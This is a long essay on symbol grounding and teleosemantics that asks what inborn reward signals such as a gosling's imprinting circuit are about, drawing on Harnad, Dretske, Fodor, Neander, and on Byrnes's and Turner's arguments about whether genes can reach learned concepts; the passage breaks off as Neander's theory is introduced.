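# Symbol grounding, teleosemantics and what inborn reward signals are about

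## What it means for an inborn signal to be about something

Many animals begin life with working reactions. A gull chick begs when it sees a simple stimulus, and a mouse has a brainstem circuit that makes it run when a bird approaches. The genome lays down such circuits, and some of them also release rewards and alarms that shape what the animal later learns. Concepts mostly come later and by another route, since genes don't contain concepts such as "bicycle" or "brother-in-law". Philosophers of mind, developmental psychologists and neuroscientists have asked whether an inborn signal refers to anything, and if so, whether it refers to a mother, a meal or a rival, or only to the sights and smells that usually accompany them. The general problem of how internal signs get their meaning is called symbol grounding. Teleosemantics is a family of answers in which meaning depends on biological function.

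Between about 12 and 16 hours after hatching, a greylag gosling forms a lasting attachment to something it sees nearby, normally a parent, and follows it from then on. Biologists call this imprinting. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz put himself in the parent's place, and the goslings followed him. Macmillan's *Some behaviors can be acquired only at certain times* describes a later experiment in which his assistants wore boots with different patterns. The goslings imprinted on the boots, and when the groups mixed, they separated again as each bird followed the pair it had imprinted on.

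Whether those goslings made a mistake depends on what their inborn circuit was about. They did if it was about mothers, since a boot is not a mother, but not if it was about large moving things, which to a gosling include a boot on a walking assistant. Or perhaps the circuit was about nothing at all, and the idea of a mistake comes entirely from the people watching. We can't tell which answer is right from the birds' behaviour, because a gosling would follow the boot in all three cases.

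### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) challenged the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation. He defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, together with explicit rules for combining them. The rules operate only on the shapes. An outsider can systematically interpret the tokens as standing for objects and states of affairs, but the interpretation plays no part in the manipulation. Harnad asked how meaning could be intrinsic to such a system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

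Harnad illustrated the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters and finds another, looks that up and finds a third, and never arrives at what any of them means. Learning a second language this way would be very hard but possible. Cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts, because they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature. A mind made purely of symbols would be in the same position as the first-language learner.

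The standard reply is that the symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, so he tried to specify a mechanism for the connection.

The mechanism starts from two abilities, telling things apart and recognising what they are. To tell two horses apart, an animal needs only what Harnad called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. It can compare two copies and register how far they differ. Recognition takes more, because the copies blend into one another without a clear boundary between, say, horses and mules. The system must therefore filter the copies into categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things it might confuse them with. Harnad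 suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, given feedback about the correct names.

Names then attach to the categories, and the names combine. Suppose that "horse" has a detector behind it and so does "stripes". Then

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

gives "zebra" a meaning with no further contact with the world. Someone who had never seen a zebra could pick one out at first sight, using only this string and the two detectors. (Harnad took the example from an actual Chinese dictionary, where the entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse".) The composite symbol inherits its grounding from its parts, and on his account the rest of the language could follow in the same manner, with the help of some logical vocabulary such as "not" and "all".

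Harnad allowed that some feature detectors may be innate, though he expected experience to supply most of them, because evolution could hardly provide in advance every category we might need. (Some later philosophers are stricter and want grounding to begin without any inborn meaning.) But Harnad also denied that a detector means anything on its own. He wrote that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and that a set of category labels is "an inert taxonomy" until the labels are combined into what could be propositions. A newly hatched gosling's circuit presumably doesn't combine labels in this way, so by Harnad's standard it is about nothing.

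That standard suits a theory of language better than a theory of alarms. It seems sensible to ask whether an alarm was false without first asking whether it has a syntax, and philosophers who study the simplest representations usually do. A deeper difficulty is that Harnad described the link between a detector and the objects it picks out as purely causal, and a boot also sets off the gosling's detector. One can reply that the detector is there to separate mothers from everything else, so responding to a boot is a mistake, but then something has to make *mothers* the relevant category. When a child learns the word "horse", other people fix the category by supplying the correct names, but nobody does this for an inborn detector.

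Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Harnad conceded that people might have first applied the word "gold" to fool's gold and still have worked their way to the real metal, which would be what they "had been trying to pick out all along". That may be true, but it presupposes a fact about what they were trying to pick out, beyond what their detectors responded to. Harnad's proposal takes this fact for granted, though a theory of meaning ought to explain it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also concludes that the proposal fails to solve the problem he posed.

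### Content and error

The proposal lacks an account of content. A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. A belief that today is sunny is true or false partly because of the weather and partly because the belief is about sun. A belief that today is hot might be false under the same sky. Misrepresentation happens when a state occurs although the thing it is about is absent or differs from how the state represents it. Many philosophers consider the capacity for misrepresentation essential to representation. If nothing could count as an error by the gosling, there is little point in saying that it represented anything.

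An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives this example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Philosophers write the brain state involved as CAT, and they call the paper you applied it to the target. The content of CAT is *cat*, and you made an error because the target does not fit that content. To describe the error this way, we have to assume that CAT means *cat*, and a theory of content has to explain why it does.

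The simplest theory is that a state of type R represents things of type C if and only if Cs cause Rs. Smoke means fire on roughly this principle, and the theory fits Harnad's detectors well. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that it makes error impossible. Since the crumpled paper caused a CAT, crumpled paper is, by this theory, among the things that CAT represents. CAT then means "cat or crumpled paper", and you were right to apply it to the paper.

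The same argument applies to any signal R. Let C₁, C₂, … Cₙ be all the things that ever set off R. The theory gives R the content "C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ". R occurs only when one of these sets it off, so R is never false. Anything that might have counted as an error becomes another item on the list. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. For Lorenz's birds, the theory implies that the circuit's signal meant *mother or zoologist or boot*, so the goslings could never be wrong.

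The crude causal theory also fails when no one has made a mistake. Suppose Mick talks about the dog he had as a child, and this reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott hasn't misperceived anything, but talk of a dog has caused a CAT thought, so on the crude causal theory CAT partly means talk of dogs. The theory therefore can't handle thoughts about absent things, which make up a large part of thinking.

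One natural repair is to let content depend only on the causes that operate in good conditions, where perhaps only cats can set off CAT. Good light and a short distance would rule out the paper but not the boot, which the gosling sees up close in daylight. Stipulating that good conditions are those in which only mothers set off the circuit would assume the answer. Counting how often each cause occurs doesn't help either, since a bird that Lorenz's assistants reared from the egg may have met many boots and no geese. If that bird is mistaken, it must be by a standard that comes from outside its own lifetime.

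### What hearts are for

In teleosemantics, the standard comes from the history of the species. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the thump was just a by-product. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, meaning what hearts did in the past that explains why selection favoured them. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander defined an item's function as doing whatever items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and that caused selection of the genotype behind the item.

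A trait can have a function of this sort even when it cannot perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier pineal glands did. Biologists need this feature of functions to speak of malfunction. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004; current version substantially revised in 2022) explains that defenders of the approach take functional norms to be descriptive, with no moral "ought" implied.

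Suppose that a state in the brain has the function of occurring when a cat is there. If it occurs without a cat, it is in error, because its function sets a standard that doesn't depend on what triggered it this time. The state is therefore not about crumpled paper, even if crumpled paper sometimes triggers it. A teleosemantic theory can also attribute error to unusual surroundings rather than damage. The gosling's circuit may be working exactly as it did in a thousand generations of healthy geese and still fail to achieve what it achieved for them, because someone has replaced the goose with a boot.

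An influential early analysis by Larry Wright held that the function of X is Z when Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current keeps him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow and persists because it does so. Wright's formula therefore wrongly makes conducting electricity the function of the grip. Requiring that X was selected for doing Z avoids this problem. The selection must generally be fairly recent, or penguins' flippers would still have the function of flying.

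Selection among genes need not be the only source of a state's function. Some theorists allow learning to confer functions too, by retaining states that proved useful. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, added derived functions, which a new state gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Something of this kind seems necessary to explain concepts such as "bicycle" and "brother-in-law", since natural selection never acted on either concept.

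According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, teleosemantic theories are controversial because they make an organism's history affect the content of its present thoughts. Two molecularly identical goslings could differ in what their signals were about if they came from different lineages. Most defenders accept this, and many other philosophers also think that content depends on things outside the body.

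The second complaint is that biology can do without selected functions. On the systemic account, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole that we want to analyse, whatever the part's history. This is a reasonable account of much of physiology. But its defenders have to say either that biology doesn't need the notion of malfunction or that to malfunction is to be statistically unusual, and the second option makes it awkward to count a defect that everybody shares as a malfunction. The historical notion of function therefore seems better suited to a theory of error.

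Teleosemanticists disagree about which description of what a circuit was selected for gives the content of its signal. In ancestral geese, the circuit attached goslings to large moving things near the nest, and so to their mothers. In a sense, selection favoured it for both. A gosling that attaches to a boot is mistaken only if the signal is about its mother, because a boot moving near the nest also fits the first description.

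### A brain in two parts

In a real brain, an inborn circuit like the gosling's sits beside many parts that learn. Recent work by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, focuses on how the two relate. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* divides the brain by whether a part starts out useful. Byrnes hypothesises that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, defined broadly and making up over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, at first produce outputs that help the animal no more often than chance, and improve by learning. They build up a learned world model, a body of concepts and predictions about how things go. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth to a genetic specification. Byrnes calls them the steering subsystem because their rewards and other signals direct what the rest of the brain learns.

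Byrnes accepts that the learning part has an elaborate inborn architecture and inborn learning rules, which may differ from place to place within it. He denies only that it starts out with useful knowledge, so his view is not the old doctrine of the blank slate.

The division creates a puzzle, which Byrnes sets out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later post in the same series. In his example, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid, and it stings. He thinks the sting comes from an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But everything that makes the remark an insult, including his knowledge of Rita, grammar and party politics, is in the learned world model, in neurons that acquired their roles during his lifetime. The puzzle, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem, is how the right pattern of activity there sets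 off the right inborn reaction. His May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, restates the problem, describing the learned model as a large data structure without labels. Asterisk's essay on his work, *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, traces the phrase "symbol grounding" to Harnad.

Harnad's problem and Byrnes's are related but different. Harnad wanted to know how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it. Byrnes wants to know how an inborn reaction gets connected to a learned concept, at least well enough for the reaction to come at suitable moments. Someone could solve Byrnes's problem completely, including the wiring diagram, and still have no view about whether the inborn signal was ever *about* insults.

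The two-part picture is also disputed, and Byrnes is unsure how mainstream it is. He admits that one could respond to his puzzle by saying that it has no solution and rejecting learning from scratch. Psychologists who think that infants have inborn concepts would be sympathetic to that response. He points out that the evidence from newborns is hard to use, because by three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue.

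The supposedly hardwired part also changes with experience. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, and one in the rat that increases the animal's appetite for salt after repeated deprivation. He thinks of these as counters or dials, each with perhaps one adjustable quantity, rather than as general learning.

Findings about the lateral hypothalamus, long associated with feeding, are harder to treat this way. According to the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, some of its neurons respond rapidly to cues that an animal has learned to associate with food, in proportion to the calories on offer, and the region supports this learning. That alone might only show that learned information arrives there from the cortex. But *The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia*, another review, reports that when researchers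 used light to silence one class of lateral hypothalamic neurons, animals learned less about cues that predicted reward and formed stronger associations between neutral cues.

This suggests that hardwired and learned functions aren't neatly divided between parts of the brain, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, whose steering subsystem is supposed to influence what the rest of the brain learns. The Asterisk essay, which is favourable to the theory, cites as evidence that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had put its specialised circuits there. It also calls the theory far from validated in its details. The theory is best treated as a working hypothesis, useful here because it makes the gap between inborn signals and learned concepts as wide as it could plausibly be.

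### Three questions about one gosling

The question of what an inborn signal is about is easy to confuse with the questions of what triggers the circuit and which learned state the circuit comes to reward. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, which he offers as an exercise and not as established biology, helps separate them. A simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything that looks roughly like a parent. During the critical period, its output trains a separate, learned recogniser on whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the training stops permanently, and the gosling finds it rewarding to be near whatever the recogniser picks out.

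Suppose the size and movement of a striped boot triggered a gosling's inborn circuit, and the gosling imprinted on the boot. It came to find the sight of that particular boot rewarding, stripes included, since it can tell its own boot from others. Neither the trigger nor the learned reward settles what the original signal was about. On one teleosemantic view, the signal was about a mother, even though no mother was ever present.

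In the wild, the large moving thing beside the nest is the mother, and she is also the one the gosling learns to recognise, so three questions have the same answer: what triggers the inborn signal, what the signal is about, and what the animal comes to care about. But answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An inborn circuit may be able to respond only to crude features, but concluding that its signal is only about those features requires a further premise about how content works, which teleosemanticists have debated for decades. Even if we could show that the signal was about mothers, it would not follow that the animal ends up caring about its mother, since Lorenz's goslings came to care about footwear instead.

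## The argument that a genome can reach only sensory cues

Lorenz's goslings followed boots because their inborn circuit responded to something much cruder than a mother. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner doubts that evolution could have done better in humans. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he argued that genes can build circuits that respond to sensory patterns, but almost certainly can't build one that responds to a learned concept such as death, family or status.

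The essay takes up Byrnes's puzzle about how a learned idea, such as the idea that Rita has just insulted him, comes to set off an inborn reaction. Turner wanted to rule out the most obvious answer, which is that genes wire the reaction directly to the idea. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People learn their concepts during life. The learned world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
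2. A given concept therefore forms at no predictable place in the brain and in no predictable code.
3. Genes can wire a circuit to detect a thought only if they can fix in advance where the circuit connects and what pattern of activity it responds to.
4. So genes cannot wire a circuit that detects the thought of death.

Psychologists who believe in inborn concepts deny that the cortex starts out this way. Turner says in a footnote that his conclusion could hold even if they are right, which seems correct. The cortex might have much inborn structure and still store the idea of death in a different place in each person. The argument depends much more on whether we can predict where and how the brain encodes a concept than on how much structure is inborn.

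To detect the thought of death, in Turner's sense, a circuit must fire when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. He accepts that genes help build the whole adult brain, including its concept of death. His argument is also consistent with people fearing death. They might come to fear it because they see that it would end everything else they care about, and that would take no special circuit.

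Turner makes an exception for the senses. Genes determine the position of the retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, so they can also connect other circuits to these cells. His example is a detector for cute faces that takes its input from these cells and releases reward. The detector needn't be accurate, and would presumably respond to a doll, but genes must have somewhere to connect it. They have nowhere to connect a detector for death. They might build a circuit that responds to the smell of a corpse, but it wouldn't respond to a telegram announcing a death.

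Turner infers that, as with death, genes can't specify circuits that detect whether someone is thinking about her family or about cheating on her partner, whether she believes that another person outranks her, or whether she has noticed a sunk cost (money or effort that she can't get back). He had previously imagined that people care about their friends because some inborn circuit detects the thought of helping a friend and rewards it. He came to think that human values and biases must arise from simpler inborn machinery, such as the brain's general learning systems and the settings that govern how each region learns.

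### Finding "tree" in a trained network

Turner reached this view through a problem in AI. Engineers who want to build an AI that values trees might write a goal that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. But before training, that model doesn't exist, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will represent the concept of a tree, or how. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reliably finds the concept. Turner thinks a genome is in the same position with respect to a brain that hasn't learned anything yet.

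The two cases differ in one important way, which he discusses. Engineers can plan but get few attempts, whereas evolution can't plan and has had an enormous number of them. Selection might have hit on a circuit that no engineer would think of. Turner grants the possibility but considers it implausible. (The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that genes could pick out a concept by examples and wouldn't need its address.)

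Turner also argues that at least one of three things must be true. Either the problem of reaching into a learned model is soluble for AI and the genome has solved it, or the genome has solved it in a way that engineers can't copy, or the genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events, which is what Turner believes. These options are exhaustive, but listing them gives no reason to prefer the last. They also overlap, because the genome might reach a few concepts while failing to reach the vast majority. That would matter a great deal if the few included family or status.

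Turner first put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, then lowered it to 3 per cent on 29 August 2022, partly because of an old dispute about Lorenz. Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, but his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. The research is a good reason to be careful with the word "innate", but it is weak evidence about whether genes can reach concepts, since a chick doesn't need a concept to peck.

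A later critic made a more serious objection in the discussion under Turner's essay. The critic argued that animals had inborn control circuits long before they had a cortex, and that evolution connected the newer parts to the older ones through signals about the state of the body. Since the cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, its concepts form already connected to them. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, without any circuit having to locate the thought first. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

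On Turner's definition, a genome may not reach a thought even when genes influence the thought's effects. If a person learns to associate armed strangers with fear, genes have influenced what the thought of armed strangers does to her without wiring anything to detect that thought. Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests and is compatible with a great deal of inborn influence on what people come to want and fear.

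### Where reading settles in the brain

Turner claims that concepts form at no predictable place in the brain, and supports this by saying that even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. Reading is a good partial test of his claim because it is so recent. In a press account carried by Disabled World, the neuroscientist Amir Amedi explained that writing is about 5,400 years old and Braille less than 200, too short a time for evolution to have shaped a part of the brain for reading. If learned functions settled in the brain at random, we would expect to find reading in a different place in every reader.

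Literate people have a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, called the visual word form area, which responds more strongly to written words than to things that look similar. *A Ventral Visual Stream Reading Center Independent of Sensory Modality* (Reich, Striem-Amit and colleagues, 2011) describes its position as strikingly reproducible from one person to another. The area responds to strings of letters whatever their case or font, and wherever they appear in the visual field.

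One explanation is that each patch of cortex has its own long-range connections, which suit it to particular jobs. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by scanning the same children at age 5 and again at 8. Fourteen of the children could not yet read at the first scan, and the patch that later became their word area responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up characters. By 8, it clearly responded more to words. The researchers could measure the connections at age 5 in eleven of these children, and those connections predicted where the word area would be three years later. The predicted location was on average about 1.3 millimetres from the real one.

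A child's own early connections also predicted the pattern of her responses to words better than a map averaged from the other children's brains did. This is a problem for both sides, because it suggests that the location of these responses is far from random but isn't a fixed point in the skull. Genes would have to specify the location by its connections.

Five-year-olds' brain connections might already reflect learning, so Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, looked at babies within a week of birth. They measured which regions' activity rises and falls together at rest. Regions that will later handle language were already more closely linked to the future word area than to the visual areas next to it.

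However, not all of this wiring is in place before children learn to read. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that the distinctive link between the word area and Broca's area, a frontal region involved in language, emerges at about 6, when reading lessons usually begin, and keeps strengthening until at least 20. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026) finds that in the first months of school, the word area is already connected differently in children who have begun to read than in those who haven't. Some connections probably help determine where in the brain reading develops, and learning to read then changes others.

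The development of face areas in the brain depends on experience. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reared macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The keepers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later paper by the experimenters, reports that the animals developed no face areas, while their areas for hands, bodies and scenes appeared in the usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally reared animals.

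If genes had wired an alarm to the usual site of the face area, the alarm in these monkeys, which were raised without seeing faces, would have received input from tissue that did something else. But almost every infant monkey sees faces, so evolution can produce wiring that depends on the face area being where a normal upbringing puts it. Imprinting in goslings likewise works because the large moving thing beside the nest is normally a goose.

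Monkeys raised without seeing faces also bear on Turner's exception for the senses. *Face processing in animal models*, a review, describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months as they grew up and still preferred to look at them. If that is right, an inborn face detector of the kind Turner allows may exist, and it may not need the cortical face areas. But Arcaro's monkeys showed no such preference, so the question is unsettled.

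### What blind people's brains show

Turner anticipated part of this. He suggested that everyone's concepts might settle into a similar arrangement, with edge detectors in one place, shape detectors next to them, and the concept of a person at some reliable distance from both. A genetically specified circuit could then locate the concept of a person by its relative position. He thought that people blind from birth were a counterexample. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that relied on the concept's position in sighted people would fail to locate it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Turner concluded that either the circuit isn't an important cause of their caring or it doesn't exist.

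Reading by touch seems at first to count against Turner's argument. Reich and colleagues scanned blind people as they read Braille and found that activity peaked where the word area is in sighted readers. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* (Ptito, Matteau and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result for recognising shapes by touch. After four days of training with a device that presents shapes to the tongue, people blind from birth recognised them using large parts of the pathway that sighted people use to recognise objects by eye. So, at least for shapes and words, the functional areas of a blind person's brain differ less from a sighted person's than Turner's argument requires.

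But the word area may do a different job in blind people. According to *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing*, it is also active when they listen to speech, researchers have linked this activity to grammar, and the area may join the language network whether or not the person learns Braille. *The reading brain*, a 2026 review, says that researchers still debate why the area responds to Braille at all. One possibility is that signals from higher brain regions drive it.

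Other recent work gives Turner more support. Readers must learn that a letter and its mirror image, such as "b" and "d", are different. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) reports that in blind readers the parietal cortex and a broad region at the side of the brain make this distinction, and the word area does not. *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* reports that blind readers' early visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in sighted people, holds information about Braille letters at a level well above raw touch. A circuit that used the edge detectors there as a guide would go badly wrong in these readers.

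Even so, Turner's conclusion about caring doesn't follow. Genes might have provided several routes to caring about people, through sight, voices and touch. Lacking the visual route would then make little difference to a blind person, even if that route matters a good deal in everyone else. The argument also works only if the concept of a person depends on the arrangement of visual areas, and the research on Braille doesn't show whether it does.

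### A place is not a code

The evidence on reading therefore goes against Turner's claim that learned functions settle in unpredictable places in the brain. It is much weaker evidence against his claim about concepts, because a concept is much more specific than a function. The same word area processes both "death" and "bread", so a circuit connected to the right spot would still have to distinguish the two words by the pattern of activity among the neurons there. That pattern must vary with the reader's language and what she has learned.

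Byrnes made this point about the concept of death. He was willing to suppose that most people store it in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre, but not that they use the same neurons. Some cultures may have two concepts of death where others have one, and small children don't have the concept at all.

Still, genes could connect an inborn circuit to a predictable region. A circuit that responded to the total activity of a face area could register that the animal was looking at a face, though not whose. Nobody cited here has shown that inborn circuits do this, but Turner's argument doesn't rule it out. His list also mixes broad categories with specific ones. A region's overall activity might reveal thinking about other people, which is a broad kind of mental activity, but noticing a sunk cost is more specific. A credence of 3 per cent seems reasonable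 for specific thoughts but overconfident for the broadest ones.

### The objection from heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller had a different objection. He thought the argument misunderstood evolution. Genetic variants that build a slightly better spine spread, and this doesn't require genes to locate the spine in a finished body. Nor do they have to locate the concept of death in a finished brain. If genes could influence only what they could locate in advance, Miller argued, they couldn't build hearts or retinas either.

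Turner agrees that evolution can favour people who avoid death, but asks what the favoured genes do in a growing brain to make people avoid it. A spine grows to much the same plan in everyone, so the genes that build one part can rely on where the next part will be. But a person's concept of death develops from what that person sees and hears, so genes can't rely on its details in the same way.

Miller's other argument was empirical and drew on studies of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. In a later review, the figure for political values was about 40 per cent, and Miller listed similar findings for religious commitment, moral attitudes and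 taste in partners. He was in effect asking how genes could influence whether a person is a conservative if they can't reach her concepts.

Turner's answer begins with mathematics. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but our ancestors had little use for it, and he doubts that genes contain circuits for it. They might instead affect how well the cortex learns in the regions that usually end up doing mathematics, or how neurons connect up in the first place. He expects a similar explanation for heritable biases. An inborn setting that makes novelty more rewarding, say, might incline people towards some political opinions without any circuit that detects politics. (This answer itself assumes that mathematics tends to settle in predictable regions, so Turner can't consistently hold that the location of learned functions is a matter of chance.)

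Heritability is a poor guide to what genes specify. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is. And if genes gave everybody exactly the same circuit for fearing death, the circuit's heritability would be zero, because there would be no variation for genetic differences to explain.

Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He took this as evidence against a theory in which genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and everything else comes from experience. Byrnes found the rise unsurprising. Suppose a girl's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never encounters any. She won't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she will have read more and met more people, so she is much more likely to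 have found the ideas that suit her.

These replies show that heritable values are compatible with Turner's view, but not that his view is true. Better evidence against him would be a genetic difference that changed how people think about one thing, such as seeking power, and nothing else. Miller himself reports that each such trait depends on very many genes with tiny effects, and that each gene affects many traits. This pattern roughly fits the idea that genes work through general settings, but it is weak evidence for that idea because height shows the same pattern.

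Miller also argued that development places little constraint on what evolution can achieve, because many animals cope well with predators, rivals and mates. Turner replied by imagining frogs that learn to recognise a deadly undercurrent, although it leaves no sign their inborn senses could pick up. Evolution might be unable to make the frogs fear the undercurrent, however many of them it killed. A biologist who studied them would see animals well adapted to dozens of other dangers, and would probably never think to list the undercurrent as one they had not evolved to fear.

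## The view that an inborn signal is about the cue that triggers it

A frog snaps at almost anything small and dark that moves across its field of view. In the wild this is often a fly or another edible insect, so the habit keeps the frog fed. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the signal that triggers the snap means "fly", "food" or just "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a rolling lead pellet has made a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "food", but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog was right about the pellet even though it got no food.

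Even if Turner is right that genes can build detectors only for sensory patterns, this doesn't settle what a detector's signal means. Several philosophers hold that a frog's signal means "food", though they don't think its eye can detect nutrients. Neander disagreed, arguing that a sensory signal is about the features the senses can detect. She developed her theory in response to difficulties in earlier attempts to base content on information.

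### Dretske's bacteria

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of indicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his revised definition was that an event of type R indicates a state of affairs C if and only if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

so that, given R, C is certain. The probability has to equal one only under certain background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions. C needn't cause R, since the two might have a common cause, and no law of nature has to connect them. Suppose that in Dretske's neighbourhood the doorbell rings only when someone is at the door. Its ringing then indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, it no longer does.

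A state can indicate only what is true, so indication alone can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, because a state can fail to perform its function.

He then found a problem with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-poor sediment on the sea floor. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen. But they might equally have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly near the bar magnet. Evolution could select for finding the sediment only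 by selecting for following the field.

A second sense would not have settled the matter. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, their signal might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Perhaps it doesn't matter what bacteria represent, but the same problem arises for people. When you see a chair across the room, you represent the chair, and not the light coming from it or the activity in your retinas, or you wouldn't try to sit on it. A theory of content has to explain how a state can be about a distant cause when nearer causes carry the same information. (Dretske's solution required the animal to learn, so it offers little help with inborn signals.)

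Dretske's demand for certainty also makes it hard to explain how a signal acquires its function. Evolution can't favour a signal for indicating food unless the signal did indicate food in some ancestors. But by Dretske's definition, if any of the signals in a given place and period indicated food, they all did. If only nine in ten of the things that ancestral frogs snapped at were edible, the probability of food given the signal was 0.9, so the signal never indicated food and can't have acquired the function of doing so. It may not even have acquired the function of indicating small dark moving things, if the ancestral frogs' eyes ever misfired.

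Dretske could reply that the misfires happened when channel conditions didn't hold. But those conditions are hard to list without already assuming what the signal is supposed to mean. He sometimes wrote of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests that indicating might come in degrees, but he never developed the idea and had earlier argued against any such loosening.

Millikan doubted that even a looser correlation would be enough. A correlation between signals and their causes holds across a whole species, and she pointed out that her visual system can't have the function of making sure that yours signals red only when something red is there.

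### Flies, food and antelopes

Fodor objected to teleosemantics on different grounds. If all flies in the frog's habitat are small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things there are flies, then snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't distinguish between them, so we may describe the frog's detector either way. If its content depends on how we choose to describe it, teleosemantics has not explained content in natural terms.

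The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Evolution selected hearts *for* pumping, not thumping, even though the two always occur together.

Fodor answered with properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a good reply. If the two properties have the same causal powers, they are plausibly one property, and a representation of one is a representation of the other. If their powers differ, a system can be sensitive to one but not the other.

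But the reply about hearts doesn't settle the frog's case, because the look of the fly and its nutritional value *both* helped ancestral frogs survive. Neander illustrated the difficulty with a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets its blood take up more oxygen. The antelope can therefore live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, and so it is better nourished, more resistant to disease and quicker to escape predators. All these effects helped the gene spread, so if a trait's function is whatever it did that caused its selection, they are all functions of the altered haemoglobin.

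The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them. Catching them fed the frog, and so helped it survive and breed. Unlike Fodor's problem, this one doesn't depend on two properties always occurring together. It would remain even if half of the small dark things in the pond had been inedible.

Some philosophers have tried to include the whole chain in what the signal means, and others have accepted the ambiguity. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food". Daniel Dennett saw no harm in indeterminate content in such cases, and David Papineau expected it in creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires. Dennett and Papineau may be right about frogs, but if content is also indeterminate in goslings, there is no fact about whether the signal behind imprinting was about mothers.

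### Neander's theory

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander proposed a theory of content for sensory and perceptual representations only. She hoped an account of these simple cases would eventually help explain the rest of thought.

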